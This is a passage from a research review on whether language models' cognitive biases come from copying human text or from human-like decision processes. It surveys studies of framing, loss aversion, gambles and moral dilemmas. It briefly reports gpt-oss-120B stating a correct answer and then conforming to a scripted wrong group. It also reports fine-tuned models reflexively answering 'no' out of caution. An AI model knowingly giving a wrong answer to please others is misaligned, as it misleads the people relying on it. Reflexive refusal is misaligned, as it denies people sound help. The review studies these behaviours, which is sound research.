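GPT-4o's λ of 1.09 with no paper in its prompt gives that claim only qualified support. Its training text presumably included many papers reporting that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. If reading those papers in training had the same effect as reading one in a prompt, its λ should have been closer to 1.8. An imitator could still arrive at 1.09 by predicting how people really answer small bets, since Yechiam and Zeif put people's λ for those bets at 1.07. The result therefore fits imitation of people's behaviour better than imitation of the best-known finding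 about it.

The fourth study also told the models to answer "using \*only\* the information provided below", which was an abstract about how strongly people weigh losses. A cooperative person given that instruction might well have answered as the abstract's participants did. The third study is better evidence of spontaneous copying, because its prompt described what other people had chosen without telling the model to rely on it.

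GPT-4o's answers after reading Brown and colleagues' abstract also show that copying can be more than repetition. The abstract gave a general result about people and no answers to these particular bets. Someone with a λ of 1.96, who otherwise valued money in proportion to its amount, would accept a bet only if the $6 gain was more than 1.96 times the possible loss. They would accept losses of $2 and $3 and reject losses of $4 or more, which gives an estimated λ of (6/4 + 6/3) / 2 = 1.75. GPT-4o averaged 1.79, close to what applying the reported λ to each bet would give, so a model may copy this bias by weighing losses more heavily than gains itself. Qwen's λ of 1.17 shows much less of this weighing, although Qwen followed the fictitious samples closely when the prompt listed what people had done with each bet.

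Copying also depended on whether the questions were asked together or one at a time. When Yechiam and Tarabeih had GPT-4o answer all the lotteries together, the reported human behaviour affected its choices only where the gain equalled the loss, so copying did not lower the expected payoff. Both models date from 2024, and these effects may differ in size in systems that reason at length before answering.

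### Recall of famous experiments

Researchers usually test whether a model is recalling something from training by changing a famous question and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

An early test of this kind came from Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, which appeared in a journal the following year. They gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems from psychology. It answered six correctly, and all twelve answers were either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. Then they altered some of the problems slightly:

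- In the cab problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. Asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%.
- In Wason's card task, a person must pick which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. With the cards listed as A, K, 4 and 7, GPT-3 correctly picked A and 7. With the same cards listed as 4, 7, A and K, it picked A and K.
- In the bat-and-ball problem, Binz and Schulz wrote that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat. GPT-3 still gave the usual wrong answer, that the ball cost $0.10.

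A hurried person might misread the third question too, but few people would give a black cab a 20% chance in a city that has none. These failures suggest that GPT-3 was matching the questions to familiar ones. In the original card task, though, the familiar answer was the correct one, which most people miss. GPT-3 also got the original cab problem roughly right, which people commonly get wrong. The training text contains both people's mistakes and the textbooks' corrections of them, so a model that recalls an experiment may show less bias than people do.

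Because of these failures, Binz and Schulz moved on to computer-generated problems. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people, and three smaller versions did no better than chance. They also repeated Kahneman and Tversky's analysis of biases, which contrasts answers to selected pairs of problems. The largest model showed three of the six biases, including a framing effect. A perfect imitator of people would have shown all six, and so would a system that decides exactly as people do.

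GPT-3 is now an old model, but newer ones have similar trouble. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and probabilities instead of written text. One task was to judge whether it is more probable that a person has a certain job, or has that job and also belongs to an activist group. The second can never be more probable than the first, yet people often pick it, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. Jev answered correctly all 500 times on the original version and incorrectly all 500 times on an edited one.

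This looks like recall of a famous answer, but it could also be due to which scenario was tested. Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 further scenarios, and Jev was always right on 11 of them and always wrong on 9. So a single edited scenario had a good chance of producing only mistakes, whether or not Jev had memorised the original. Imperatrice and colleagues say the contrast does not establish memorisation.

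Jev's results on framing are harder to explain by a stable human-like bias. It chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, but the loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points in the original problem and lowered it by 11 points in the edited one. A shared way of valuing gains and losses should shift the probability in the same direction in both problems. A small sunk-cost effect (a greater willingness to continue a project because money has already been spent) did persist after editing. Mentioning past spending raised the probability of investing by 5 to 6 points in the original problem and about 9 in the edited version.

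### New topics and new wording

Chandramouli and Gernand split their scenarios into two halves to check whether the framing effect depended on which topics had which wording. In one half, the outbreak and the reserve fund had gain wording and the storm and the wildfire had loss wording. In the other half, the wordings were swapped. Without information cards, all six models had a framing gap of at least 23 points in each half.

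Recall of the 1981 disease problem may explain part of the bias that remained when the models could read cards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then chose the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak worded as deaths, where they chose it in 66 and 59 of 90 runs, respectively. That scenario is the closest to the 1981 problem, but it is also the only one in which people "will die", and Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which feature was responsible. Recall can't explain why GPT-4o-mini gambled most often on the reserve fund, where it took the safe option in only 19 of 90 runs, compared with 40 of 90 for the outbreak.

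Small changes in wording also mattered. Chandramouli and Gernand reworded each original scenario twice, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss framing the same. Without cards, the size of the gap differed between the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. People's answers might also vary with phrasing, but a 50-point swing is as large as the framing effect among the original students. This is a reason not to treat any precise number, such as a match with the 1981 percentages, as a measure of how human a model is.

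### Telling the model which experiment it is in

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) separated whether the story is familiar from whether the model knows what is being tested, which most tests combine. Some prompts named the framing experiment, and others presented the same choice as a routine task. Each kind of prompt came with either the textbook disease story or an invented one about a logistics failure. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with roughly 160 trials for each combination of prompt, story and wording. The table gives the framing effect, the percentage choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording.

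| Prompt | Textbook disease story | Invented story |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 2 points | 2 points |
| Names the framing experiment | 62 points | 79 points |

Without the name, gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the sure option and showed almost no framing effect. With the name, it showed a larger effect than the students did in 1981, and the effect was strongest on the story it could not have memorised. Bose argues that this rules out recall of the textbook percentages, but not a looser kind of copying, in which the model has learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and acts accordingly. The design had only one story of each kind, so the difference between the stories (62 versus 79) is less certain than the difference the name made.

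Bose found a more vivid example of the same pattern in a test of conformity, in which several scripted participants give an obviously wrong answer before the model replies. On the textbook version, gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt described a routine task, but followed them 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In some replies it stated the correct answer and then went along with the group. The two Llama models tested hardly conformed under either prompt.

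When Bose's prompt described the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing, and named the experiment, the framing effect reversed, to −32 points on the disease story and −46 on the invented one. The character version of the objection predicts this reversal, although the sentence describing the model's character may simply have worked as an instruction to go against expectations.

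Given Bose's results, Chandramouli and Gernand's gaps of 27 to 79 points might have been smaller if their prompt had not opened with "You are a participant in a decision-making study". That sentence is less explicit than naming the framing effect but more of a hint than a routine task would give. The two studies share no models, so comparing them can't show whether the sentence made a difference. Such hints may also matter more over time. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), on simulations of groups of people, reports that newer models recognise such experiments more often, and concludes that more capable models are therefore less suitable for replicating them.

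Direct tests suggest that verbatim recall is limited outside the famous cases. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, whether it recalled each of 180 published papers and what size of effect each had found. It reported recalling 14, and none of the effect sizes it gave for them fell within 0.20 of the original. Models are therefore unlikely to reproduce human results in general by recalling published numbers, though this test is weak evidence about the Asian disease problem, which is far better known than the average paper.

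Models can also match people on material that is too new to recall. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compared human and model judgements about whether someone had broken a rule, such as a restaurant's ban on dogs. Its scenarios were new and did not appear online until after the models' training had ended. The models' judgements still tracked people's, even where people responded in unexpected ways. That counts against the recall version of the objection but not the prediction version. The result may not transfer to decision biases, because the study tested judgements about rules rather than choices between gambles.

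### Where in training the biases arise

If models don't just look up the answers, their biases must come from something more general that they learned. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether models learn this in pretraining or later. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, a method they call cross-tuning. They used three random seeds for each pairing, which produced 12 models.

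Itzhak and colleagues described each model's pattern of biases by scoring it on 32 of them, including framing and loss aversion. Most of the questions came from a benchmark with 200 scenarios per bias, such as a decision facing a quality assurance manager in the semiconductor industry, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. Scores range from −1 to 1, with positive scores for the expected human bias and negative scores for its opposite.

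If the biases came from instruction data, models that shared a dataset should have similar patterns. If they came from pretraining, models that shared a pretrained network should. Itzhak and colleagues compared the two groupings with the silhouette score, which for each model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group, and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping groups. Grouping by pretrained network gave an average of 0.104, grouping by instruction dataset gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014.

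Pretraining mattered more, but its score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same pretraining were on average 1.18 apart and models with different pretraining 1.33 apart, a difference of about 12%. On the finer measure, which used every scenario separately, the scores were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data. Both were statistically significant, so instruction data also had some influence.

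The finding held up in a second set of models, versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on Tulu-2 or the ShareGPT dataset. But the experiment has limits. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small number of added parameters, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They varied instruction data but not reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the results don't show how much human raters contribute. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so a grouping by pretrained network does not show that the text is the cause.

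This result has to be reconciled with an earlier finding, by the same three researchers and a colleague, that instruction tuning introduces or amplifies biases. The untuned networks scored close to zero in the reported tests. After its original instruction tuning, T5 scored 0.50 on one measure of belief bias and OLMo scored −0.32, and most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction associated with their pretrained network. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which later training brings out. The untuned networks may also have scored near zero because they were poor at answering questions.

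The imitation objection and the hypothesis of a shared decision structure both predict that the bias originates in pretraining. Pretraining is where a network learns to predict what people write, so a network that copied the bias from text would pick it up there. But predicting people's choices is also easier for a network that computes something like what people compute, such as gains and losses from a reference point. A network that learned to do this would learn it in pretraining too, and would keep the bias when developers changed the instruction data. Both explanations make the observed grouping about equally likely, so by Bayes' rule it should not change anyone's view of which is right.

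The opposite result would not have helped either. People wrote many of the instruction examples, so a network could have copied their answers or learned from them how to weigh options.

OLMo learned from human writing, but after instruction tuning it had negative scores on the certainty effect and on one of the two measures of belief bias, meaning it leaned the opposite way from people. On the other belief-bias measure it leaned the human way, with a score of 0.53. The negative scores are awkward for both sides of the debate, because training on human text evidently does not guarantee every human bias, whether a model copies answers or learns to decide as people do.

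To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the pretraining text while keeping the network the same, for instance by training the network on text that contains no human choices to copy. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on several bodies of text but rejected the idea as too costly.

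## Do models answer as they would if they were predicting people?

The size of a bias might show whether a model copies it from people, though the stage of training at which it appears doesn't. A model that only predicts human answers, and predicts them well, should show biases of the same size and direction as people's. Several teams have made this comparison and mostly found poor matches. The argument from mismatch is that the models are therefore not imitating people.

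### Predicting choices between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison. It starts from choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 choices between gambles, and keeps the 9,831 problems that stated the probabilities and gave participants feedback. At least 15 people had answered each problem. A problem might offer a choice between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10.

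The prompts asked what a participant would choose, what share of participants would choose each gamble, or what "you" would choose. The models answered either at once or after reasoning step by step. The table covers models that reasoned first and then predicted a participant's choice. It shows how well their predictions correlated with people's real choices and with a rule that always takes the gamble with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

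| Who answered | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

People follow the expected-value rule loosely, but GPT-4o predicted that they would follow it almost perfectly. Its own choices were nearly as close to the rule, with a correlation of 0.90. Two sets of answers that correlate this strongly with the same rule must also correlate with each other, at a minimum of

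0.94 × 0.90 − √((1 − 0.94²) × (1 − 0.90²)) ≈ 0.70

GPT-4o chose much as it expected people to choose. We would expect this if the prediction version of the imitation objection were right, but that version doesn't explain why the predictions were wrong. GPT-4o may instead have based its predictions on its own choices, by working out which gamble was better and assuming that people would choose it too. This possibility complicates any test that compares own-choice and predicted-choice prompts.

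The models looked rational only when they reasoned before answering. When GPT-4 Turbo answered immediately, its predictions correlated 0.60 with people's choices and 0.41 with the expected-value rule. Liu and colleagues found that these quick answers were best described by a mixture in which the model sometimes weighed the probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them.

A network trained on human writing may predict such rational choices because, as Liu and colleagues point out, editors remove mistakes from books and news articles before anyone trains on them. People also overestimate each other's rationality. In a second experiment, models read descriptions of 47 choices that someone had made between bundles of sweets, and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Human participants' judgements in an earlier study had closely matched those of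 a rational model (a correlation of 0.98). GPT-4o's judgements correlated 0.97 with the participants'. It seems to have learned how people think others decide, which differs from how people actually decide.

Another result from Liu and colleagues supports this reading. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions became less rational and closer to the human participants' actual choices.

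### Three pairs of gambles

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people in the United States on far fewer problems. They wrote three pairs of gambles that resemble classic ones without duplicating them, so that models would be less likely to recall the usual answers.

| Pair | Gamble A | Gamble B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
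| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version in which the same amounts were losses. Some questions stated the probabilities, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble and left the chooser to work out the odds.

Among the seven frontier models in the main comparison, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated between 0.86 and 1 with the expected-value rule. The conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, correlated below 0.5 with it. None of the seven correlated above 0.42 with people, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest.

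The choice of gambles limits what the 0.42 figure can show. People's choices correlated only 0.14 with expected value, and Ge and colleagues say this is probably because they selected gambles on which people tend to depart from it. On such gambles, a model that calculates expected values is bound to look unlike people. Liu and colleagues used a broader set of problems and found correlations with people as high as 0.64.

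Even so, models and people differ in more than how strongly they favour gambles. A model that chose a gamble 90% of the time wherever 55% of people chose it, and 10% of the time wherever 45% did, would correlate perfectly with people. Low correlations therefore mean that models and people also differ in which gambles they favour and under which conditions.

Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models were highly sensitive to whether a gamble involved gains or losses, that people were considerably less sensitive, and that reasoning models were hardly sensitive at all. This sounds like a finding about framing effects, but it concerns something else. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, whereas the two wordings of the Asian disease problem describe the same one. Their score for each pair is

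1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of choices going to one of the two gambles. A chooser scores 1 by reversing its choice exactly when gains become losses. The table applies the formula to four imaginary choosers facing pair 2.

| Chooser | Takes the 80% gamble when it can win | Takes the 80% gamble when it can lose | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
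| Values amounts by their square root, as in prospect theory | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The square-root chooser takes the certain gain because √3,500 (about 59.2) is more than 0.8 × √5,000 (about 56.6), and it gambles on losses for the same reason. It gets a perfect score while following the human pattern from 1981, which is to avoid risk with gains and take it with losses. A low score therefore doesn't show that conversational models have an exaggerated human framing effect, and a high score doesn't show that reasoning models would resist the change of wording in the disease problem, although Chandramouli and Gernand cite the contrast in a study of that kind of framing. The contrast is also weak evidence about how reliably human text produces that effect.

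The coin-flipper's score also suggests that some of people's apparent consistency may be noise. People were much less decisive than the models, and the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to their answers implies that people chose almost at random between losses when the probabilities were stated.

The fitted curves are weak evidence that people and models share a decision structure. With the probabilities stated, the exponent on amounts was 0.87 for people and between 0.79 and 0.93 for the seven frontier models. But the 95% confidence interval for people runs from 0.32 to 3.59, so the data barely constrain the shape of the human curve. Ge and colleagues themselves advise reading such estimates cautiously.

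The match between models and people also depended on how the question presented the gambles. When it listed past payoffs instead of stating probabilities, conversational models chose much more like people and followed the expected-value rule less closely, while people followed the rule more closely.

### Biases larger than people's

In gambling studies, models tend to be more rational than people, but in moral dilemmas they can be more biased. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to emulate people's decisions in realistic dilemmas or to advise on them. One of their studies, described in the preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, a preference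 for doing nothing over acting.

The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which a roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Models tend to answer no both when asked whether they would leave the call to help and when asked whether they would stay on it rather than help, although the two answers contradict each other. People did not show this bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, and the models showed it across prompting methods.

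A model that imitates people could easily produce the stronger-than-human omission bias. It could learn how people divide between two answers and then favour the more common one too heavily, for instance by squaring the odds. In the 1981 study, 72% of students chose the sure program under one framing and 22% under the other. Squaring the odds would turn these figures into about 87% and 7%, widening the gap from 50 points to 80.

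The preference for "no" is harder to explain as an exaggeration of people's answers. When people split evenly between two answers, the odds are 1 to 1, and squaring them changes nothing. If rewording a question doesn't change people's answers, exaggerating those answers can't produce a model whose answer changes with the wording.

Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably come from the fine-tuning stage of post-training. Developers may have rewarded cautious replies, and a cautious assistant often says no. Defenders of the character version of the objection could accept this and say that the bias belongs to the assistant. But the assistant would then differ from ordinary people, so reproducing how people answer could not explain its answers. For omission bias, the human-like part might come from human writing and the excess from post-training.

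### The same bias from a different process

Models can match people on average while deciding differently. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between the same two options 100 times. They weren't told the odds, but after each round they saw what both options had paid. Each model ran in two formats, an ordinary chat and one that repeated the full payoff history in every prompt.

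The table compares the results with a last-outcome rule, which always picks whichever option just paid more. The rate at which this rule would choose option B is easy to calculate for three of the four tasks.

| Option A | Option B | People choosing B | Models choosing B | Last-outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | +1 nine times in ten, otherwise −10 | 71% | 74–90% | 90% |
| always 0 | −1 nine times in ten, otherwise +10 | 28% | 14–49% | 10% |
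| 6 half the time, otherwise 0 | 9 whenever A pays 0, otherwise 0 | 65% | 50–61% | 50% |

In the first two tasks, people and models both acted as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. Most choosers took Option B in the first task, although it loses 0.1 per round on average, and most avoided it in the second, although it gains 0.1. From the averages alone, the models would appear to share this human bias, often in a stronger form.

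The models differed from people, however, in the order of their choices. Across all four tasks, the models' choices agreed with the last-outcome rule 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and format, compared with 67% for people. After a loss of 10, the models avoided option B for one round and then went back to it. People were most willing to take B three rounds after the loss, and then gradually became less willing again. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this rise and fall to people's search for patterns in the sequence.

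People also reacted to surprises in a way that the models did not. Among people who had just chosen the safe option in the first task, 48% switched to option B after seeing it win 1, but 58% switched after seeing it lose 10. A chooser who followed the latest payoff would switch more often after the win.

The large gap between models in the second task arose because GPT-4o mini in the chat format behaved most like a chooser that repeats an option after a positive payoff and otherwise switches. Option A always pays 0 and option B usually pays −1, so such a chooser switches almost every round and takes B about half the time. The model's 49% rate of choosing B therefore has little to do with rare events.

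Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that the models' focus on the latest payoff comes from learning to predict the next word, where recent text usually matters most. If so, the models neither copied human answers nor weighed the options as people do, and their resemblance to people in these tasks is largely a coincidence. Both models are small and date from 2024, so larger ones might track more of the payoff history.

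### What a mismatch counts against

These results are strong evidence that models' answers don't accurately predict what people would choose. They are much weaker evidence against the imitation objection, because a model can imitate people inaccurately. The best support for this reply comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that models' explicit predictions of people differed from people's actual choices in roughly the same way as the models' own choices did. A fair test of imitation would compare a model's choices with its own predictions of people's choices, whether or not those predictions are accurate.

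That picture may come from textbooks. A psychology textbook may emphasise that people reverse their choice in the disease problem and mention the percentages only in passing, if at all. A model that learned the reversal but not the percentages would exaggerate the effect. Bose's results fit this, since gpt-oss-120B showed a larger framing effect than the students did once the prompt named the experiment. Writers also rarely record choices round by round, so an imitator could learn the average result of a repeated gamble without learning that people become warier some rounds after a loss.

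However, if critics use this reply to attribute overly rational answers to edited text, overly biased ones to textbooks and odd ones to the assistant's character, no result could count against imitation. Each explanation needs to predict a result before the experiment. The squared-odds account makes such a prediction, but the models' preference for "no" contradicts it.

The mismatch counts just as much against the view that models share our decision structure, because a model that weighed options by the same computations as people should also produce answers of about the same size. This table uses Bayes' rule to show how much the mismatch lowers the probability of each view, with invented starting probabilities and chances of a mismatch.

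| How the model produces its answers | Starting probability | Chance of a mismatch | Probability after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts people accurately | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Predicts people from an inaccurate picture | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| Decides as people do | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Decides in some other way | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

Imitation as a whole falls only from 0.60 to 0.55, because inaccurate imitation gains most of what accurate imitation loses. Shared decision structure falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

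The 0.3 for shared structure reflects the possibility that the same computation can run with different settings. Two people can both be loss-averse, one with a λ of 1.2 and the other with a λ of 2, and a model could differ from the average person in the same way. A difference in the size of a bias is therefore weaker evidence against shared structure than a difference in process. Horowitz and Plonsky found a difference in process, and changing λ would not turn a chooser that follows the last payoff into one that looks for patterns over many rounds. Shared structure is very unlikely for the two models they tested on that kind of task.

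The probability that a model decides in some other way, which includes having preferences unlike ours, rises from 0.20 to 0.33. The probability of inaccurate imitation rises by the same factor. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested chose the gamble with the higher expected value very consistently, as someone who preferred more money would. They could also be doing arithmetic because the question looks like an arithmetic problem, without caring about money. Their lack of human biases doesn't help to decide between these explanations, so neither a match nor a mismatch with people proves whether a model has preferences.

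## Can the same biases arise without human choices to copy?

Pretraining a small network takes little compute, and its developers can keep human choices out of the training data. If such a network still develops something like the human biases, copying human choices isn't the only way to get them. The biases could also come from how people use language. A reader who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean something other than "400 people will die" has a reason to choose differently under the two wordings.

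### A network trained only on sums

In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a network called Arithmetic-GPT from scratch. It has the same basic design as the models behind chatbots but only about 10 million parameters, compared with about 7 billion for OLMo-7B. Its vocabulary has 320 tokens, mostly the whole numbers from 0 to 300 and arithmetic signs, so it cannot process ordinary sentences.

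A computer program generated the training data, one million equations of the kind used to calculate the expected value of a gamble. Two examples are 0.5\*100=+50 and 30\*0.79-261\*0.83=-192.93. The network learned to predict the next token in these equations, which contain no record of human choices.

In the main version, the numbers occur about as often as they do in daily life. Probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, as they do in English phrases that describe chances. Small amounts are much more common than large ones, following a curve that fits debits from British bank accounts. In a comparison version, all probabilities from 0 to 1 and all amounts from 0 to 300 are equally likely.

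Zhu and colleagues then froze the network and gave it gambles from earlier experiments with people, written as sums. For each choice, they recorded an embedding for each of the two gambles and a third for the difference between them. An embedding is a list of 320 numbers that represents the input in the network's final layer. They fitted a logistic regression to find the weights on these numbers that best predict what share of people chose each gamble. With three embeddings per choice, the regression can have up to 960 weights.

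The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained on the choices13k trials without feedback. For the last column, Zhu and colleagues fitted the regression to 90% of the data and tested it on the other 10%.

| Basis of the prediction | Fitted to all the data | Tested on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers | 69.3% | 56.4% |
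| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers with spoiled answers | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| The same network without training | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Embeddings from Llama 3 70B, gambles described in words | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | – |
| Expected value | 31.6% | – |
| Neural network trained on the human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% |

The two columns use slightly different measures, so the untrained network can do better in the second. The network couldn't learn correct arithmetic from the version with spoiled answers because the equations there no longer gave reliable results.

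A network that learned only sums therefore holds information that predicts human choices better than prospect theory does. The result did not depend on the huge number of equations, since training on 10,000 gave the same 57.7% on new data. The network also predicted choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, explaining 67.8% and 95.5% of the variation in two datasets, against 53.4% and 36.1% for the standard theory of such choices.

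### What the 70.8% leaves out

Arithmetic-GPT never processed a human choice, but the regression on its embeddings was fitted to thousands of them. The regression explained 33.1% of the variation in new data even when the network's parameters were random, and 57.7% after the network was trained on sums. The 57.7% is probably a fairer figure than 70.8% to compare with prospect theory's 51.5%, because prospect theory has only a handful of adjustable numbers and so has little room to fit accidental patterns.

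The network that learned from uniform numbers predicted nearly as well as the one that learned from realistic numbers, scoring 69.3% on all the data and 56.4% on new data. This helps the case against copying in one respect, because the uniform numbers contain no trace of human decisions. The realistic numbers contain a faint one, since bank debits record what people bought.

The most important limit is that the network makes no choices. On new sums with realistic numbers, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.98. A program that took the gamble with the larger of these answers would follow expected value almost perfectly and show no human bias. The human pattern appears only when a formula fitted to people is applied to the embeddings.

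Llama 3's embeddings explained 66.2% of the variation in people's choices, but when Zhu and colleagues asked it to choose between the gambles, the probabilities it gave its answers explained only 14.2%. A network can therefore contain information that predicts a bias without that information guiding its behavior.

### Curves like prospect theory's

Zhu and colleagues also looked at how Arithmetic-GPT represents amounts. They took the embeddings for values from −300 to +300 and reduced each to a single number, keeping similar embeddings close together. Plotted against the amounts, these numbers roughly traced the S-shaped value function of prospect theory, though with jumps that the smooth human curve lacks.

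The best-fitting curve had an exponent of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses, and a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.4. Typical human estimates are an exponent between 0.5 and 0.9 and a λ of about 2.25, so the network's curve bends more and its loss aversion is weaker. Its representation of probabilities was closer to that of humans, with a curvature of 0.58 compared with classic human estimates of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

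Networks trained on uniformly distributed numbers showed fewer of these human-like distortions, and so did Llama 3. The uniform network lacked much of the curvature but still predicted people's choices almost as well, so most of the predictive success must come from something else in the embeddings. Llama 3 was the only large language model that Zhu and colleagues examined, and its result is a reason not to assume that such models have picked up these curves.

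The curves could produce the reversal in the Asian disease problem, but only with additional assumptions. With lives counted as percentages of the 600, the sure program is worth 33.3^0.42 (about 4.4) under the lives-saved wording, and the gamble is worth about 2.3. Under the deaths wording, the sure program is worth −1.4 × 66.7^0.45 (about −9.3), and the gamble about −5.4. The sure program therefore has the higher value under the lives-saved wording and the lower value under the deaths wording, which matches the students' choices.

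That calculation requires someone to have first written survivors as positive numbers and deaths as negative ones. Arithmetic-GPT can't do this conversion because it doesn't process words. A network that learned only arithmetic may therefore help explain why people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, but not why a change in wording switches them between the two.

### Value as rank in a sample

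The distribution of amounts in the realistic sums comes from *Decision by sampling* (Stewart, Chater and Brown, 2006), whose theory of human choice offers a reason why frequent small amounts would bend the curve. On this theory, people judge an amount by comparing it with a sample of other amounts, some from the current situation and some from memory, because they have no inner scale of value. The amount's subjective value is its rank in the sample.

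Suppose the remembered amounts run from $1 to $300 and follow the power law that Zhu and colleagues used, in which the frequency of an amount x is proportional to x^−0.945. Then $10 is larger than about 37% of them and $20 is larger than about 49%, so going from $10 to $20 raises the rank by 12 percentage points. Going from $110 to $120 raises it by less than 2 points, because few remembered amounts lie between them. If all amounts were equally common, both steps would raise the rank by about 3.3 points and the value function would be a straight line, so its curvature comes entirely from the amounts the person has seen before.

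Loss aversion could arise in the same way. If people remember relatively more small losses than small gains, a $50 loss falls at a higher percentile of remembered losses than a $50 gain does of remembered gains, so it counts for more. This doesn't obviously explain Arithmetic-GPT's λ of 1.4, because the program that wrote its sums used the same distribution for the amounts it added and the amounts it subtracted.

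The theory also applies to decoys, because the sample includes the options on offer. In the beer example, the target costs $1.80 and rates 50, and the competitor costs $2.60 and rates 70. A toy version of the theory limits the sample to the beers on the menu. Each beer's score is the share of the others it beats on price plus the share it beats on quality, with a tie counting as half a win. With only these two beers on the menu, each scores 1. Adding the decoy, which costs $1.80 and rates 40, raises the target's score to 1.25. The target beats one of the two other beers on quality (0.5), and on price it beats one and ties with the other (0.75). The competitor still scores 1. A real shopper would also remember other beers, which would dilute the effect, but the effect would still favour the target.

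In a later review, Stewart argues more generally that the distribution of risks and rewards in the environment shapes people's risky decisions through mental tools that are not specific to risk. If so, a network and a person could develop similar curves because they were exposed to similar numbers. Internet text is full of prices, wages and odds, so a language model could learn such a distribution from passages in which nobody makes a choice.

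This weakens the support that premise 1 gives the imitation objection. The training text does record a vast number of human choices, as the premise says, but a human-like curve in a model no longer shows that the model learned it from those choices, because numbers alone might have produced it. This makes the hypothesis of a shared decision structure somewhat more plausible.

Arithmetic-GPT represents a loss of 100 as further from zero than a gain of 100, but this is not a preference, because the model has no tendency to avoid the loss or seek the gain. If anything, the experiment shows another way a network without preferences could come to resemble people, which makes the resemblance weaker evidence of a preference.

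### "At least 200 people will be saved"

The framing effect in the Asian disease problem may have a linguistic explanation. Program A's description gives the fate of 200 people and leaves out the other 400, while the gamble's description covers all 600. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that this difference might cause the effect, and that adding the fate of the other 400 changes the effect radically.

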